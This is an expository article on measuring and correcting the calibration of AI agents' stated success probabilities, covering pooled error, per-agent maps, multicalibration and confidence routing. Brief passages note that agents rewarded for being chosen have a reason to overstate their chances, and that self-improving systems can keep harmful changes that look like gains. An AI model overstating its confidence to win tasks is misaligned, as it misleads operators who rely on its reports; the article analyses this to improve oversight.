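Errors cancel only when some agents are overconfident and others are underconfident, but in many of the experiments so far, the agents all erred in the same direction. For example, the three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were all overconfident before starting work. A pool with equal shares of the three would still be overconfident by about 50 percentage points.

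Newer models vary more in their calibration. In Sánchez's chart-reading test, Fable 5 understated its accuracy by 8 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro overstated its own by 14. If Fable 5 read 64% of the charts and Gemini read the rest, average confidence and average accuracy would both be about 92%. Confidence and accuracy could still differ at particular stated values, because the two models needn't state each value equally often.

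### Agents that start from the pool's base rate

Agents with different success rates might state similar probabilities because they judge each task sensibly but start from the wrong base rate. A predictor trained on many agents' records could learn to make the same error if it had no information about which agent produced each record. It would learn what promising tasks look like and how often the whole population succeeds.

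The effect is easy to calculate in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.39 at 0.8 and about −1.39 at 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, an agent updates on evidence by adding ln L to the log-odds, where L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the evidence is among successes than among failures.

Suppose that the evidence is distributed in the same way among every agent's successes, and in the same way among every agent's failures. Then L is the same for all agents. Let b_a be agent a's base rate, b the pooled base rate, s the stated probability and t_a the agent's true chance given the evidence. The true chance starts from the agent's own base rate, and the statement starts from the pool's:

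logit(t_a) = logit(b_a) + ln L

logit(s) = logit(b) + ln L

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the evidence:

logit(t_a) = logit(s) + logit(b_a) − logit(b).

Each agent's statements are therefore off by a constant amount in log-odds. For example, a strong agent with a base rate of 0.8 and a weak agent with a base rate of 0.2, mixed in equal shares, have a pooled base rate of 0.5. A stated probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, but the true odds are 16 to 1 for the strong agent (a probability of about 0.94) and 1 to 1 for the weak agent (a probability of 0.50).

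A simple example shows how the pool stays calibrated. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. A favourable sign appears on 80% of the tasks an agent will complete and 20% of those it will fail. Both agents state a success probability of 0.8 when they see the sign and 0.2 when they don't.

| | Tasks at 0.8 | Successes at 0.8 | Tasks at 0.2 | Successes at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 680 | 640 (94%) | 320 | 160 (50%) |
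| Weak agent | 320 | 160 (50%) | 680 | 40 (6%) |
| Pool | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

The plain average of 94% and 50% is 72%, but the pool reaches 80% because the strong agent says 0.8 more than twice as often as the weak one. Whatever the particular numbers, the pool is calibrated at every stated value if evidence looks the same in all the agents. Their combined record is then just like the record of one agent with the pooled base rate, and s is the right probability for that agent.

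The population stays calibrated only while its pooled base rate matches the one the agents start from. If the weak agent handled 80% of the tasks and both agents kept stating 0.8 and 0.2, only 65% of the tasks they rated at 0.8 would succeed.

Near 0 and 1, a constant shift in log-odds changes a probability by only a few percentage points. When the weak agent states 0.99, its true chance of success is about 0.96, so it fails on about 4% of those tasks instead of 1%. That difference matters if someone skips checking when the agent states 0.99.

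### When different base rates do no harm

Different base rates cause no calibration error if each agent accounts for its own base rate when it states a probability. In the example, the strong agent would then say 0.94 with the sign and 0.50 without it, and the weak agent would say 0.50 with the sign and 0.06 without it. Each agent would succeed on half of the tasks where it said 0.50, so knowing which agent said it would add no information about the chance of success.

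A population has per-agent calibration if the pool is calibrated and, at each stated value, every agent that states it has the same success rate. Pooled calibration does not require these equal success rates.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups of people, whose base rates are 50% and 30%, and a score that includes the group's base rate. The same score then means the same probability in both groups, but their error rates still differ. At any threshold applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share of its negative cases above the threshold and a smaller share of its positive cases below it. This follows from an identity Chouldechova published in 2017, and only equal base rates or a perfect classifier would avoid the difference.

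The same happens with agents. Suppose someone accepts every result with a stated probability of 0.9 or above without checking it. With the corrected numbers, 40 of the strong agent's 200 failures are accepted, and none of the weak agent's 800 are. The strong agent states 0.94 on many tasks and a few of them fail, but its 0.94 is calibrated, so it is not overconfident.

An agent's average confidence on failed tasks also depends on its base rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that, for any perfectly calibrated classifier, the base rate fixes the ratio between two kinds of average error. In terms of agents,

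b × (1 − average statement on successes) = (1 − b) × average statement on failures.

The strong agent's average stated probability of success is 0.59 on the tasks it fails, and the weak agent's is 0.15. Someone who looked only at failures would think the strong agent was much worse calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated.

### A lower limit on the error

An agent's average statement and its base rate are enough to put a lower limit on its calibration error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the ECE in a form without bins, as the expected value of |r(P) − P|, where P is the stated probability and r(P) is the success rate at that value. An average of absolute gaps can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average gap, so

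E|r(P) − P| ≥ |E[r(P)] − E[P]| = |base rate − mean stated probability|.

The last step holds because averaging the success rates over all stated values gives the overall success rate. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) uses Jensen's inequality to extend the same argument to squares and other powers of the gap.

Suppose two agents have base rates that are d apart, and their statements have the same mean, m. The distances from m to the two base rates add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. The two agents therefore can't both have a calibration error below d/2. A and B reach this limit, since their base rates are 0.4 apart and each has an error of exactly 0.2.

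The limit is lower if the stronger agent's average statement is higher than the weaker agent's. If the difference is g, at least one agent has an error of (d − g)/2 or more. In the example with the favourable sign, the base rates are 0.60 apart (d) and the average statements are 0.608 and 0.392, about 0.22 apart (g). The limit is therefore 0.19, which is the error that both agents have.

The limit applies no matter how well the agents can tell easy tasks from hard ones. In the experiment by King and colleagues, two of the models succeeded 44% and 31% of the time on business workflows. If both models stated the same average chance of success, at least one would be off from its actual success rate by at least 6.5 points.

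### Ten coding agents and an outside predictor

The closest measured case with separate agents is in Cao (2026), *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*. The confidence came from an outside predictor, not the agents. The predictor read the record of each coding run as it unfolded, estimated the chances of success and failure, and stopped the run once either estimate reached 95%. Cao used about 5,000 runs by ten agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each agent, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine agents' runs.

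When the predictor stopped runs because success looked nearly certain, its average confidence was 96.6% and 94.7% of those runs succeeded, a pooled gap of about 2 points. For gpt-5-mini, the gap was 19 points, because only 78% of the runs expected to succeed did so.

Opposite errors explain little of this difference, because with an average confidence of almost 97%, the predictor could hardly have underestimated the other agents' success. Pooling hid the error by diluting it. Only 235 of the 2,465 forecasts of success were for gpt-5-mini, so its 19-point gap added less than 2 points to the pooled gap, though that was still more than nine tenths of the total.

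As expected, the predictor's forecasts of success were wrong more often for agents with lower success rates (rank correlation −0.79). But when Cao applied the log-odds shift derived above, using each agent's actual success rate, gpt-5-mini's gap fell only from 0.186 to 0.142.

The shift seems to work better for forecasts of failure, where it reduced the pooled gap from 0.106 to 0.042, but nearly all of that improvement comes from 25 forecasts about gemini-3-pro. That model's recorded success rate in this test was 100%, so every forecast of failure was wrong, and the shift set them all to zero. For claude-opus-4.6, the gap fell only from 0.111 to 0.105.

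The derivation assumed that the same evidence means the same thing for every agent. If gpt-5-mini's failing runs looked unusually similar to other agents' successful ones, that could explain the remaining error, but Cao did not investigate the cause. Large differences were also uncommon. In a further test, one predictor scored pairs of agents it had not trained on. After the shift, the median difference between the two agents' gaps was 0.018 for forecasts of success and 0.039 for forecasts of failure.

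The errors for gpt-5-mini and claude-opus-4.6 persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold. They did not clearly recur on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The predictor was never confident enough there to forecast a success for gpt-5-mini, and it made only 45 forecasts of failure for claude-opus-4.6, too few to tell whether the error recurred.

Per-agent figures are often missing because each agent's record is short. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) reports a pooled ECE of 0.16 for several language models but omits the figure for each model, since each had judged only 20 statements. That is a sensible reason, but the pooled ECE still can't show how well calibrated each model is.

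### Groups of questions within one model

Some studies measure cancellation more clearly, but across groups of questions answered by a single model rather than across agents. Although the arithmetic is the same, these studies can't show how often errors cancel in real populations of agents.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested the model Laya on 1,065 questions that another language model had written and labelled. Laya reads a text and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. Its pooled ECE was 0.073, which looks acceptable.

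On the 270 questions with twelve options, Laya's average confidence was 95% and its accuracy 72%. On the 681 questions with three to five options, its confidence was 63% and its accuracy 69%. These gaps of +22 and −5 points partly cancel, so the average gap across these questions and two smaller groups is less than 3 points.

Khan and Misri compare the pooled ECE with 0.143, the plain average of the four groups' ECEs. This comparison overstates the cancellation, because the plain average gives a group of 25 questions the same weight as the group of 681, and the errors of the two smallest groups could be due to chance. Weighted by the number of questions, the average is about 0.107, so roughly a third of the error cancels when the groups are pooled. No more can cancel here because errors cancel only within a bin, between questions with similar confidence.

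The hidden errors made the model harder to recalibrate. Khan and Misri tried temperature scaling, which uses a single constant to make a model's probabilities flatter or sharper. The twelve-option questions needed much flatter probabilities, while the questions with three to five options needed slightly sharper ones. Using one constant for all the questions raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Using a separate constant for each group lowered it to 0.039 on questions left out of the fitting.

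They also looked for a confidence threshold above which Laya would be wrong about 10% of the time. Laya could answer only 7% of the questions with a single threshold, but 45% with a separate threshold for each group, even though its stated confidence was unchanged. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the groups apart.

A group of questions can contain smaller groups with opposite errors. Among the questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese texts and overconfident by 15 points on Arabic ones. A correction for the whole group would fix its average but leave Laya miscalibrated on both languages.

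Khan and Misri knew which groups to compare, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, 2026) searched for groups that nobody had defined in advance. Their method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors near each other, then averages the errors among neighbours. They first tried it on artificial data with three clusters, in which the true log-odds were the stated log-odds plus −1, 0 or +1. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

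Such a mixture is only roughly calibrated. At a stated 0.7, the three clusters have success rates of 46%, 70% and 86%, which average 68% if the clusters are equally common at that value. The errors of the agents that started from the pool's base rate cancelled exactly because the stronger agent stated high values more often.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 language models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the search found a group whose calibration error was at least 0.06 higher than the error on the whole test set. The groups contained an average of 41% of the test questions.

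A search for badly calibrated groups will find some by chance, so the search was repeated on six combinations after shuffling the outcomes it used. The real data gave larger differences than the shuffled data in all six. But for one model, Qwen3-8B, the shuffled data still gave an average difference of 0.063, compared with 0.135 for the real data. A difference of 0.06 can therefore arise by chance for at least some models, so the count of 18 may be somewhat too high.

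A pooled figure can also hide differences between languages, even when their errors don't cancel. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were about 71% accurate in English, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23, and about 36% accurate in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.43. With so many wrong answers in the African languages, the larger error must be mostly overconfidence, so pooling the languages would average the errors instead of cancelling them.

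The average can still mislead when one group is much larger than another. If 95% of the questions were in English and the rest in African languages, the pooled ECE would be at most 0.95 × 0.23 + 0.05 × 0.43 = 0.24, almost the same as for English alone. Users of African languages would face an ECE of 0.43, nearly twice as high. Correcting each model separately in each language reduced the ECE for the African languages to about 0.05 on questions not used to fit the correction.

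Grimbly also found that the comparison depends on which English questions are included. Over all the questions, the ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was about equal, the ECE was 0.09 lower in the African languages, because the models answered many of those English questions confidently and wrongly. Similarly, one agent may look worse calibrated than another because it received harder tasks.

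## Can every agent in a population be calibrated at once?

Correcting each agent separately can make every agent in a population roughly calibrated, if each has enough recorded outcomes. A single shared correction usually can't, although it may remove most of the error when the agents err in the same direction.

Three coding agents that reviewed finished patches overstated their chances of success, GPT by 38 points, Gemini by 55 and Claude by 34, or about 42 on average. Subtracting that average from every stated probability leaves Gemini about 13 points too high, Claude about 8 too low and GPT about 4 too low. This single correction reduces the average error from 42 points to about 8.

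If agents A and B both state a 0.7 probability of success, but A succeeds 90% of the time and B succeeds 50% of the time, a shared correction can't calibrate both. Their average error is already zero, and any function of the stated probability alone turns 0.7 into the same number for both agents. The correction has to depend on which agent made the statement.

### A map for each agent

The simplest solution is to fit a separate recalibration map to each agent's own record. The three usual kinds differ in how freely they can bend the agent's numbers. In log-odds, with s for the statement and c for the corrected probability, the first two are:

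temperature scaling: logit(c) = logit(s) / T

Platt scaling: logit(c) = a × logit(s) + b

Temperature scaling moves stated probabilities towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from 0.5 when T is below 1. It leaves a stated probability of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move any other across 0.5. If an agent says 0.73 but succeeds 35% of the time, temperature scaling cannot lower its stated probability below 0.5.

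Platt scaling adds a second constant, b, which moves all the statements up or down. (The version given earlier uses the statement itself in place of its log-odds.) With a = 1, this is exactly the shift that corrects an agent whose only mistake is starting from the pool's base rate. But two constants allow the map only one smooth shape, so it can only approximate the correction when the agent's errors follow another pattern.

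Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability should never fall as the stated probability rises. It starts from the observed success rate at each stated probability. Wherever the rate falls from one stated probability to the next, the method merges the two and assigns both their combined success rate. It repeats this until the rates no longer fall, which produces a step function.

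Suppose an agent states success probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on 50 tasks each. It succeeds on 50% of the tasks where it says 0.5 and 70% where it says 0.7, but only 70% where it says 0.9. The table gives the best fit of each map to this record, using log loss to measure fit for the first two maps.

| Stated probability | Success rate | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
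|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both lower the 0.9, but they also change the 0.7, which was already correct. Isotonic regression matches the observed success rates exactly, so it fits chance variation as well as real error. With 50 tasks at each stated value, those rates could easily be off by six or seven points.

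Temperature scaling sometimes fails in practice too. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models in several languages. Fitting a separate temperature for each language on 500 items lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, but applying the English temperature to other languages overcorrected and left the models 2.1 points underconfident. No single temperature helped two of the models, both from the Qwen3.5 family.

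An agent can't learn from any of these maps which of its tasks are hard. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence that language models stated in their answers to questions from 20 benchmarks. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.034, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610. The Brier score improved from 0.326 to 0.232, only slightly better than the roughly 0.25 that a constant forecast would score on these questions.

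Separate maps can, however, improve discrimination across the pool. When A and B both say 0.7, the pooled AUROC is 0.50. If A instead says 0.9 and B says 0.5, and each does half the tasks, the pooled AUROC rises to 0.74 because the stated probabilities now show that A is the better agent. The AUROC within each agent's own record is still 0.50.

### What 100 outcomes per model can do

Hayes and colleagues also tested how useful a small number of outcomes is. Their predictor, Pinocchio, is a small model that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. They trained it on about 32,000 answers from seven models, then applied it to models outside the training set.

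It still ranked answers well for the new models, but its probabilities were badly off, with an ECE between 0.21 and 0.30 for four open models. Hayes and colleagues then fitted a separate map for each model on 100 graded answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this over 25 random splits. The pooled ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression.

Three models whose answers had been part of the training had less calibration error to correct. Their average ECE fell from 0.096 to about 0.064 with either method. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since each test used only about 550 answers.

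Platt scaling sometimes did better than isotonic regression, the more flexible method. When Hayes and colleagues left whole subject areas out of training and fitted the maps on about 100 answers from the missing area, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.080. Recalibration didn't restore the discrimination that Pinocchio lost on unfamiliar subjects.

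These were single answers to benchmark questions, which take much less work to grade than long agent tasks. At 100 graded tasks per agent, a population of 50 agents would need 5,000, and each new version of an agent would need another 100.

### Agents with short records

Suppose a new agent completes 9 of its first 10 tasks. Taking 90% as its base rate trusts ten tasks too much, while using the population's rate of 60% ignores them. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two by treating the population's rate as if it were a number of earlier tasks. If the population counts as 20 tasks, the estimate is

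(9 + 0.60 × 20) / (10 + 20) = 21 / 30 = 70%.

The estimate for an agent with no record is the population's success rate, 60%. As outcomes arrive, the estimate depends more on the agent's own record, and after 90 successes in 100 tasks it is 85%.

The weight of 20 tasks should reflect how much the agents' true success rates differ. The standard model behind this formula assumes these rates follow a beta distribution with mean b, and a weight of m tasks corresponds to a variance of b(1 − b)/(m + 1). With b = 0.6 and m = 20, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. If the agents differed more, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the right weight would be 5 tasks and the new agent's estimate would be 80%.

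Partial pooling can apply to maps as well as base rates. Suppose the new agent starts from the pool's base rate of 60%, so that its statements need only a shift in log-odds. With the unpooled estimate of 90%, the map would turn a stated 0.8 into 0.96. With the pooled estimate of 70%, it gives 0.86, which is much safer to act on after ten tasks.

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, apply the same idea to groups of cases within one model. They fit one map to all the data and another to each group, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the group's constants and the shared ones. A small group's map therefore stays close to the shared map unless the group's outcomes give strong evidence against it. On six tabular datasets, including medical records, the method matched or improved on strong shared maps in log loss and Brier score. The gains on images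 and text were less consistent. The same mathematics could be used with agents in place of groups.

Partial pooling deliberately biases the estimates for unusual agents toward the population average. If the new agent really does succeed 95% of the time, the method will underrate it for its first few dozen tasks. Partial pooling lowers the average error over many agents, but only if the population is a sensible guide to the new agent. For a new version of a very strong agent, the records of earlier versions may be a better starting point than the records of other agents.

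### Groups that overlap

Correcting each agent separately may not be enough, because an agent's errors can differ between kinds of work. In *Zuse* (2026), a report on a model that makes decisions in European languages, the gap between the largest version's confidence and its accuracy ranged from −7 to +9 points across sources of questions. The gap varied across languages by little more than sampling noise. A new task therefore needs its own calibration more than a new language does.

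Fitting a separate calibration map to every combination of agent, task type, language and customer would leave most maps with almost no data. Fitting one map per agent and then one per task type is also unreliable, because every task has both an agent and a task type, and the second correction can undo the first.

Multicalibration deals with overlapping groups directly. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed it as a standard of fairness. Their concern was that a lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be calibrated for the group, yet they would be unfair to the members most likely to repay. Multicalibration asks for approximate calibration in every one of a chosen family of groups, including smaller groups inside larger ones. For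 each group S and each range v of stated probabilities,

|E[Y − P | the task is in S and P is in v]| ≤ α,

where α is the largest error one will tolerate. A cell is the set of tasks in one group whose statements fall in one range. The method for reaching this standard is a simple loop:

1. Look for a cell in which the mean outcome differs from the mean statement by more than α.
2. Shift all the statements in that cell by the difference.
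3. Sort the new statements into ranges again and repeat until no such cell is left.

For A and B, the loop takes two steps. When A states 0.7, the mean outcome is 0.9, so the loop raises those statements to 0.9. It then lowers B's statements from 0.7 to 0.5, and both agents are calibrated.

With overlapping groups, it isn't obvious that the loop ever stops. The proof that it does uses the Brier score. Let w be the share of all tasks that fall in the cell, and let δ be the mean outcome minus the mean statement there. Shifting the statements by δ lowers the Brier score by

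w × (E[(P − Y)²] − E[(P + δ − Y)²]) = w × (2δ × E[Y − P] − δ²) = wδ²,

because E[Y − P] within the cell is δ. If every cell holds at least a share γ of the tasks, each step lowers the score by more than γα². The Brier score starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so the loop must end within 1/(γα²) steps. A shift may spoil the calibration of an overlapping group, but the loop can't go round in circles, because every shift lowers the same score.

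With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 2,000 steps, or 500 if the initial Brier score is 0.25. For A and B, each step lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so two steps account for the whole drop from 0.21 to 0.17 found in the previous section.

The proof assumes that one knows the true mean outcome in each cell. In practice one has only a sample, and the loop keeps choosing cells that look bad in that sample, so it tends to pick out bad luck. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding a little random noise to the measured averages, a technique from research on data privacy, which keeps the loop from adapting too closely to individual outcomes. Their guarantee for new cases needs a number of outcomes that grows in proportion to

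log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is now the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more groups therefore requires little extra data, but halving the tolerance α multiplies the requirement by about 45. The computing time is a different matter, since it grows in proportion to the number of groups when the method checks them one by one.

### Groups found by the method

The loop needs a list of groups, and people who run many agents may not know which groups matter. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that needs only a list of features. For agents, the features might be the agent's name, its tools, the task type and the length of the request.

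The method fits a series of decision trees that predict the remaining error from these features and the current stated probability. Each branch of a tree ends in a group of similar cases with similar stated probabilities, which serves as a cell that no one had to define in advance. The method uses the trees to correct the stated probabilities, then starts another round with the corrected ones. It stops when another round would raise the log loss on held-out data. If the first round would raise it, the method leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

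Cells with stated probabilities near 0 or 1 need more tasks than other cells, because a few dozen tasks without a failure are weak evidence that failures never happen. MCGrad accounts for this by adding up p(1 − p) over the tasks in a cell, where p is the stated probability, and requiring a minimum total. By this measure, 100 tasks at a stated 0.99 count for about as much as four tasks at 0.5.

In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, Tax and colleagues found that it improved the log loss of 89% and the ECE of 86%, so about one model in seven saw no improvement in ECE. These are strong results on real traffic, but large web services record far more outcomes than most agents do.

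Two studies from October 2026 apply multicalibration to language models. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predicted whether answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct. They grouped the answers by topic and by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or retracted an earlier claim.

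Grouping answers by topic alone hid large calibration errors. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91% for the rest. This example has fewer than 100 answers and was chosen to illustrate the point, but the overall results agree with it. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on new questions by 4.5% to 15% on the four benchmarks.

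Most of the improvement came from the first and simplest correction, a single map applied to all the answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the single map lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137. Adding topic groups lowered it to 0.127, and using topic and reasoning groups together lowered it to 0.112. Across the four benchmarks, the single map provided between 65% and 86% of the total gain. Someone with few outcomes should therefore fit the single map first and add groups only when there is enough data.

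*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) studies models that grade by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges tend to favour the answer in a certain position, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. Each of these biases is a calibration error in a recognisable group. The study ran MCGrad on a numerical summary of the two answers, without naming the biases, and found no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of 14 tests.

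That count depends heavily on sample size. The judge passed the position test on 709 comparisons with a worst-group error of 13.4%, but failed the length test on about 74,000 with an error of 5.6%. The reductions in error are better evidence, with medians of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Telling the method which biases to look for lowered the errors further, by about a third on average for length.

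Sometimes it is uncertain which group a case belongs to. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) treats the population as a mixture of hidden groups with different typical features. Its method makes predictions that are calibrated under every plausible way of dividing the population. This can be easier than the natural approach of identifying the groups first and then calibrating within each, because it doesn't require finding the true division.

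It also takes less data. The total calibration error in any group after T cases grows like T^(1/2), compared with T^(2/3) for the natural approach. Ignoring constants, the error after 10,000 cases is 100, compared with about 464 for the natural approach.

But Dai and colleagues assume that the hidden group makes no difference to the outcome once the visible features are known. Hidden agents can easily break this assumption. If a service passes requests to A or B at random without identifying the agent, the requests look the same, but A still succeeds on 90% of them and B on 50%. The best estimate for each request is then 0.7, and the guarantee would not cover the two agents separately.

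### Training agents on their own outcomes

These methods all correct an agent's statements from outside. The alternative is to train the agent to make better ones. In the October 2026 study, Hathidara trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent made six attempts at each task and stated its confidence at every step. Its reward depended partly on how close each stated confidence was to the final outcome, usually measured by the Brier score.

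Four versions of this training lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without reducing the agent's success rate. A control that rewarded only correct formatting barely changed the ECE.

Much of this gain came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, presumably because failed attempts ran longer. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Applying a correction to the agent's stated probabilities could have achieved most of the gain without changing the model.

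Training also improved discrimination, which an outside map for a single agent can barely do. Over the first three steps, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, but this gain came from better discrimination between tasks, not between attempts at the same task.

The training method may explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers confidence at every step of every attempt, which teaches the agent that the task is hard. The agent can learn what distinguishes a good attempt only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

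The evidence for this division is thin, though. The improvement between tasks was statistically significant in only one of the four versions, and the comparisons within tasks used just 7 to 13 tasks with mixed outcomes. TextWorld, another text-based simulation, was also an exception. Training there improved the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones by 0.27 in AUROC at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but the improvement disappeared when all steps were counted.

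### How much "every group" covers

Multicalibration ensures calibration only for groups that someone named or that the method could build from the features it had, though descriptions of it often say "every group". Suppose A succeeds on 90% of bug fixes and 50% of database migrations, B does the reverse, and both state a success probability of 0.7 for every task. If the four combinations of agent and task are equally common, the success rate is 70% for A, for B, for bug fixes and for migrations. All four groups are perfectly calibrated, but every stated probability is wrong by 20 points for the combination it refers to. The loop would stop at once unless its list of groups included the combinations.

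Adding ever smaller groups doesn't solve the problem, because at the extreme each task would be its own group, and calibration would require knowing the true chance of success on every task. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the family of groups. They acknowledge that the guarantee may mean little for a group with few examples or with features too crude to identify its stronger members.

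Estimates for small cells are uncertain even when someone has named the cells. With 100 agents, five kinds of task and ten ranges of stated probability, there are 5,000 cells, so 100,000 recorded outcomes spread evenly would give each cell 20. If the true success rate in every cell were 80% and the agents said exactly that, the observed rate would still differ from 80% by more than 10 points in about 16% of cells, or nearly 800, by chance alone. A loop with α = 0.1 and no protection against noise would adjust the stated probabilities in all of these cells and make each one less accurate.

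Partial pooling would shrink these false corrections, but it would also shrink real ones in cells of the same size. Reducing the typical random error in each cell to 2 points would require 400 outcomes per cell, or two million in all. Most operators will have to use fewer groups, chosen to suit the decisions that depend on them.

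## What happens when stated probabilities are used to choose between agents?

When each task goes to the agent that states the highest probability of success, the chosen agents' stated probabilities can be miscalibrated even if every agent is calibrated. They tend to be too high, because an agent is more likely to be chosen for a task when it has overestimated its chances. The chosen agent may be no better than the others, and agents that gain from being chosen have a reason to overstate their chances.

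### The highest of several calibrated numbers

Suppose half of all tasks are easy enough that every agent completes them, and the other half are so hard that every agent fails. Each agent independently judges correctly whether a task is easy or hard 80% of the time. It states a 0.8 probability of success if the task looks easy and 0.2 if it looks hard. Every agent is calibrated, since it completes 80% of the tasks that look easy to it and 20% of those that look hard.

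Now an operator gives each task to an agent that states the highest probability of success. With two agents, at least one says 0.8 on 96% of the easy tasks (1 − 0.2²) and on 36% of the hard ones (1 − 0.8²). When the chosen agent says 0.8, it therefore succeeds 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.36) = 73% of the time. With five agents, at least one says 0.8 on nearly all the easy tasks and on 67% of the hard ones, and the success rate falls to 60%. As the number of agents grows, the rate approaches the base rate of 50%, because at least one agent says 0.8 on almost every hard task.

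The operator errs by ignoring the statements of the agents not chosen. When both of two agents say 0.8, the chosen agent has a 94% chance of success, but when they disagree, the chance is 50%. When only one of five agents says 0.8, that agent succeeds 1.5% of the time. The chosen agent's stated probability stays calibrated only if the other agents' statements add no information about whether that agent will succeed. That is plausible when agents fail for unrelated reasons, but not when every agent's success depends on how hard the task is.

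This resembles the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to be worse than it looks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes it for AI systems that propose and test changes to themselves. Suppose a change does harm of size e, and a test measures its effect with a random error whose standard deviation is also e. The test is right on average. But if the system keeps the change only when the test shows an improvement, the tests that show one overstate the effect by about 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about e/2.

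An operator can correct winning statements with a recalibration map fitted only to winners. In the example, the map would turn a winning 0.8 into 0.73 with two agents and 0.60 with five, so it needs refitting whenever an agent joins or leaves. Using all the agents' statements is better where possible, because it also distinguishes the 94% cases from the 50% ones.

### An audit of confidence routing

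Many multi-agent systems use confidence routing, in which the most confident agent gets the next turn. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited one such system on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. In each round, every agent privately gave an answer and its confidence in that answer. The most confident agent then wrote a message that all the agents could read.

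The agents' average confidence was 79%, but only 52% of their private answers were correct. Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 on problems not used to fit it, while the AUROC stayed at 0.72. The 0.008 somewhat understates the remaining calibration error, since the corrected ECE was between 0.028 and 0.047 with bins that each held the same number of answers. The Brier score, which needs no bins, fell from 0.302 to 0.208, compared with 0.250 for always stating 52%.

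The correction greatly changes which answers pass a confidence threshold. Before it, 75% of the answers had a confidence of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were correct. Afterwards, only 14% reached 0.7, and 91% of those were correct. But applying the same increasing map to every agent can't change which agent is most confident, except by creating ties, so it does little to improve routing.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with a second model, Gemma, and with multiple-choice biology questions. The table compares the accuracy of the most confident agent's answer with that of a randomly chosen valid answer.

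| Model and questions | AUROC | Most confident agent | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma, biology | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

Routing by confidence did worse than random choice in three of the four settings. The paper gives no confidence intervals for those three, so the smallest gap, 3.7 points, may be partly due to chance. The 11-point loss with Gemma on mathematics is easier to explain. Gemma's AUROC there was 0.44, which means its wrong answers tended to come with higher confidence than its correct ones.

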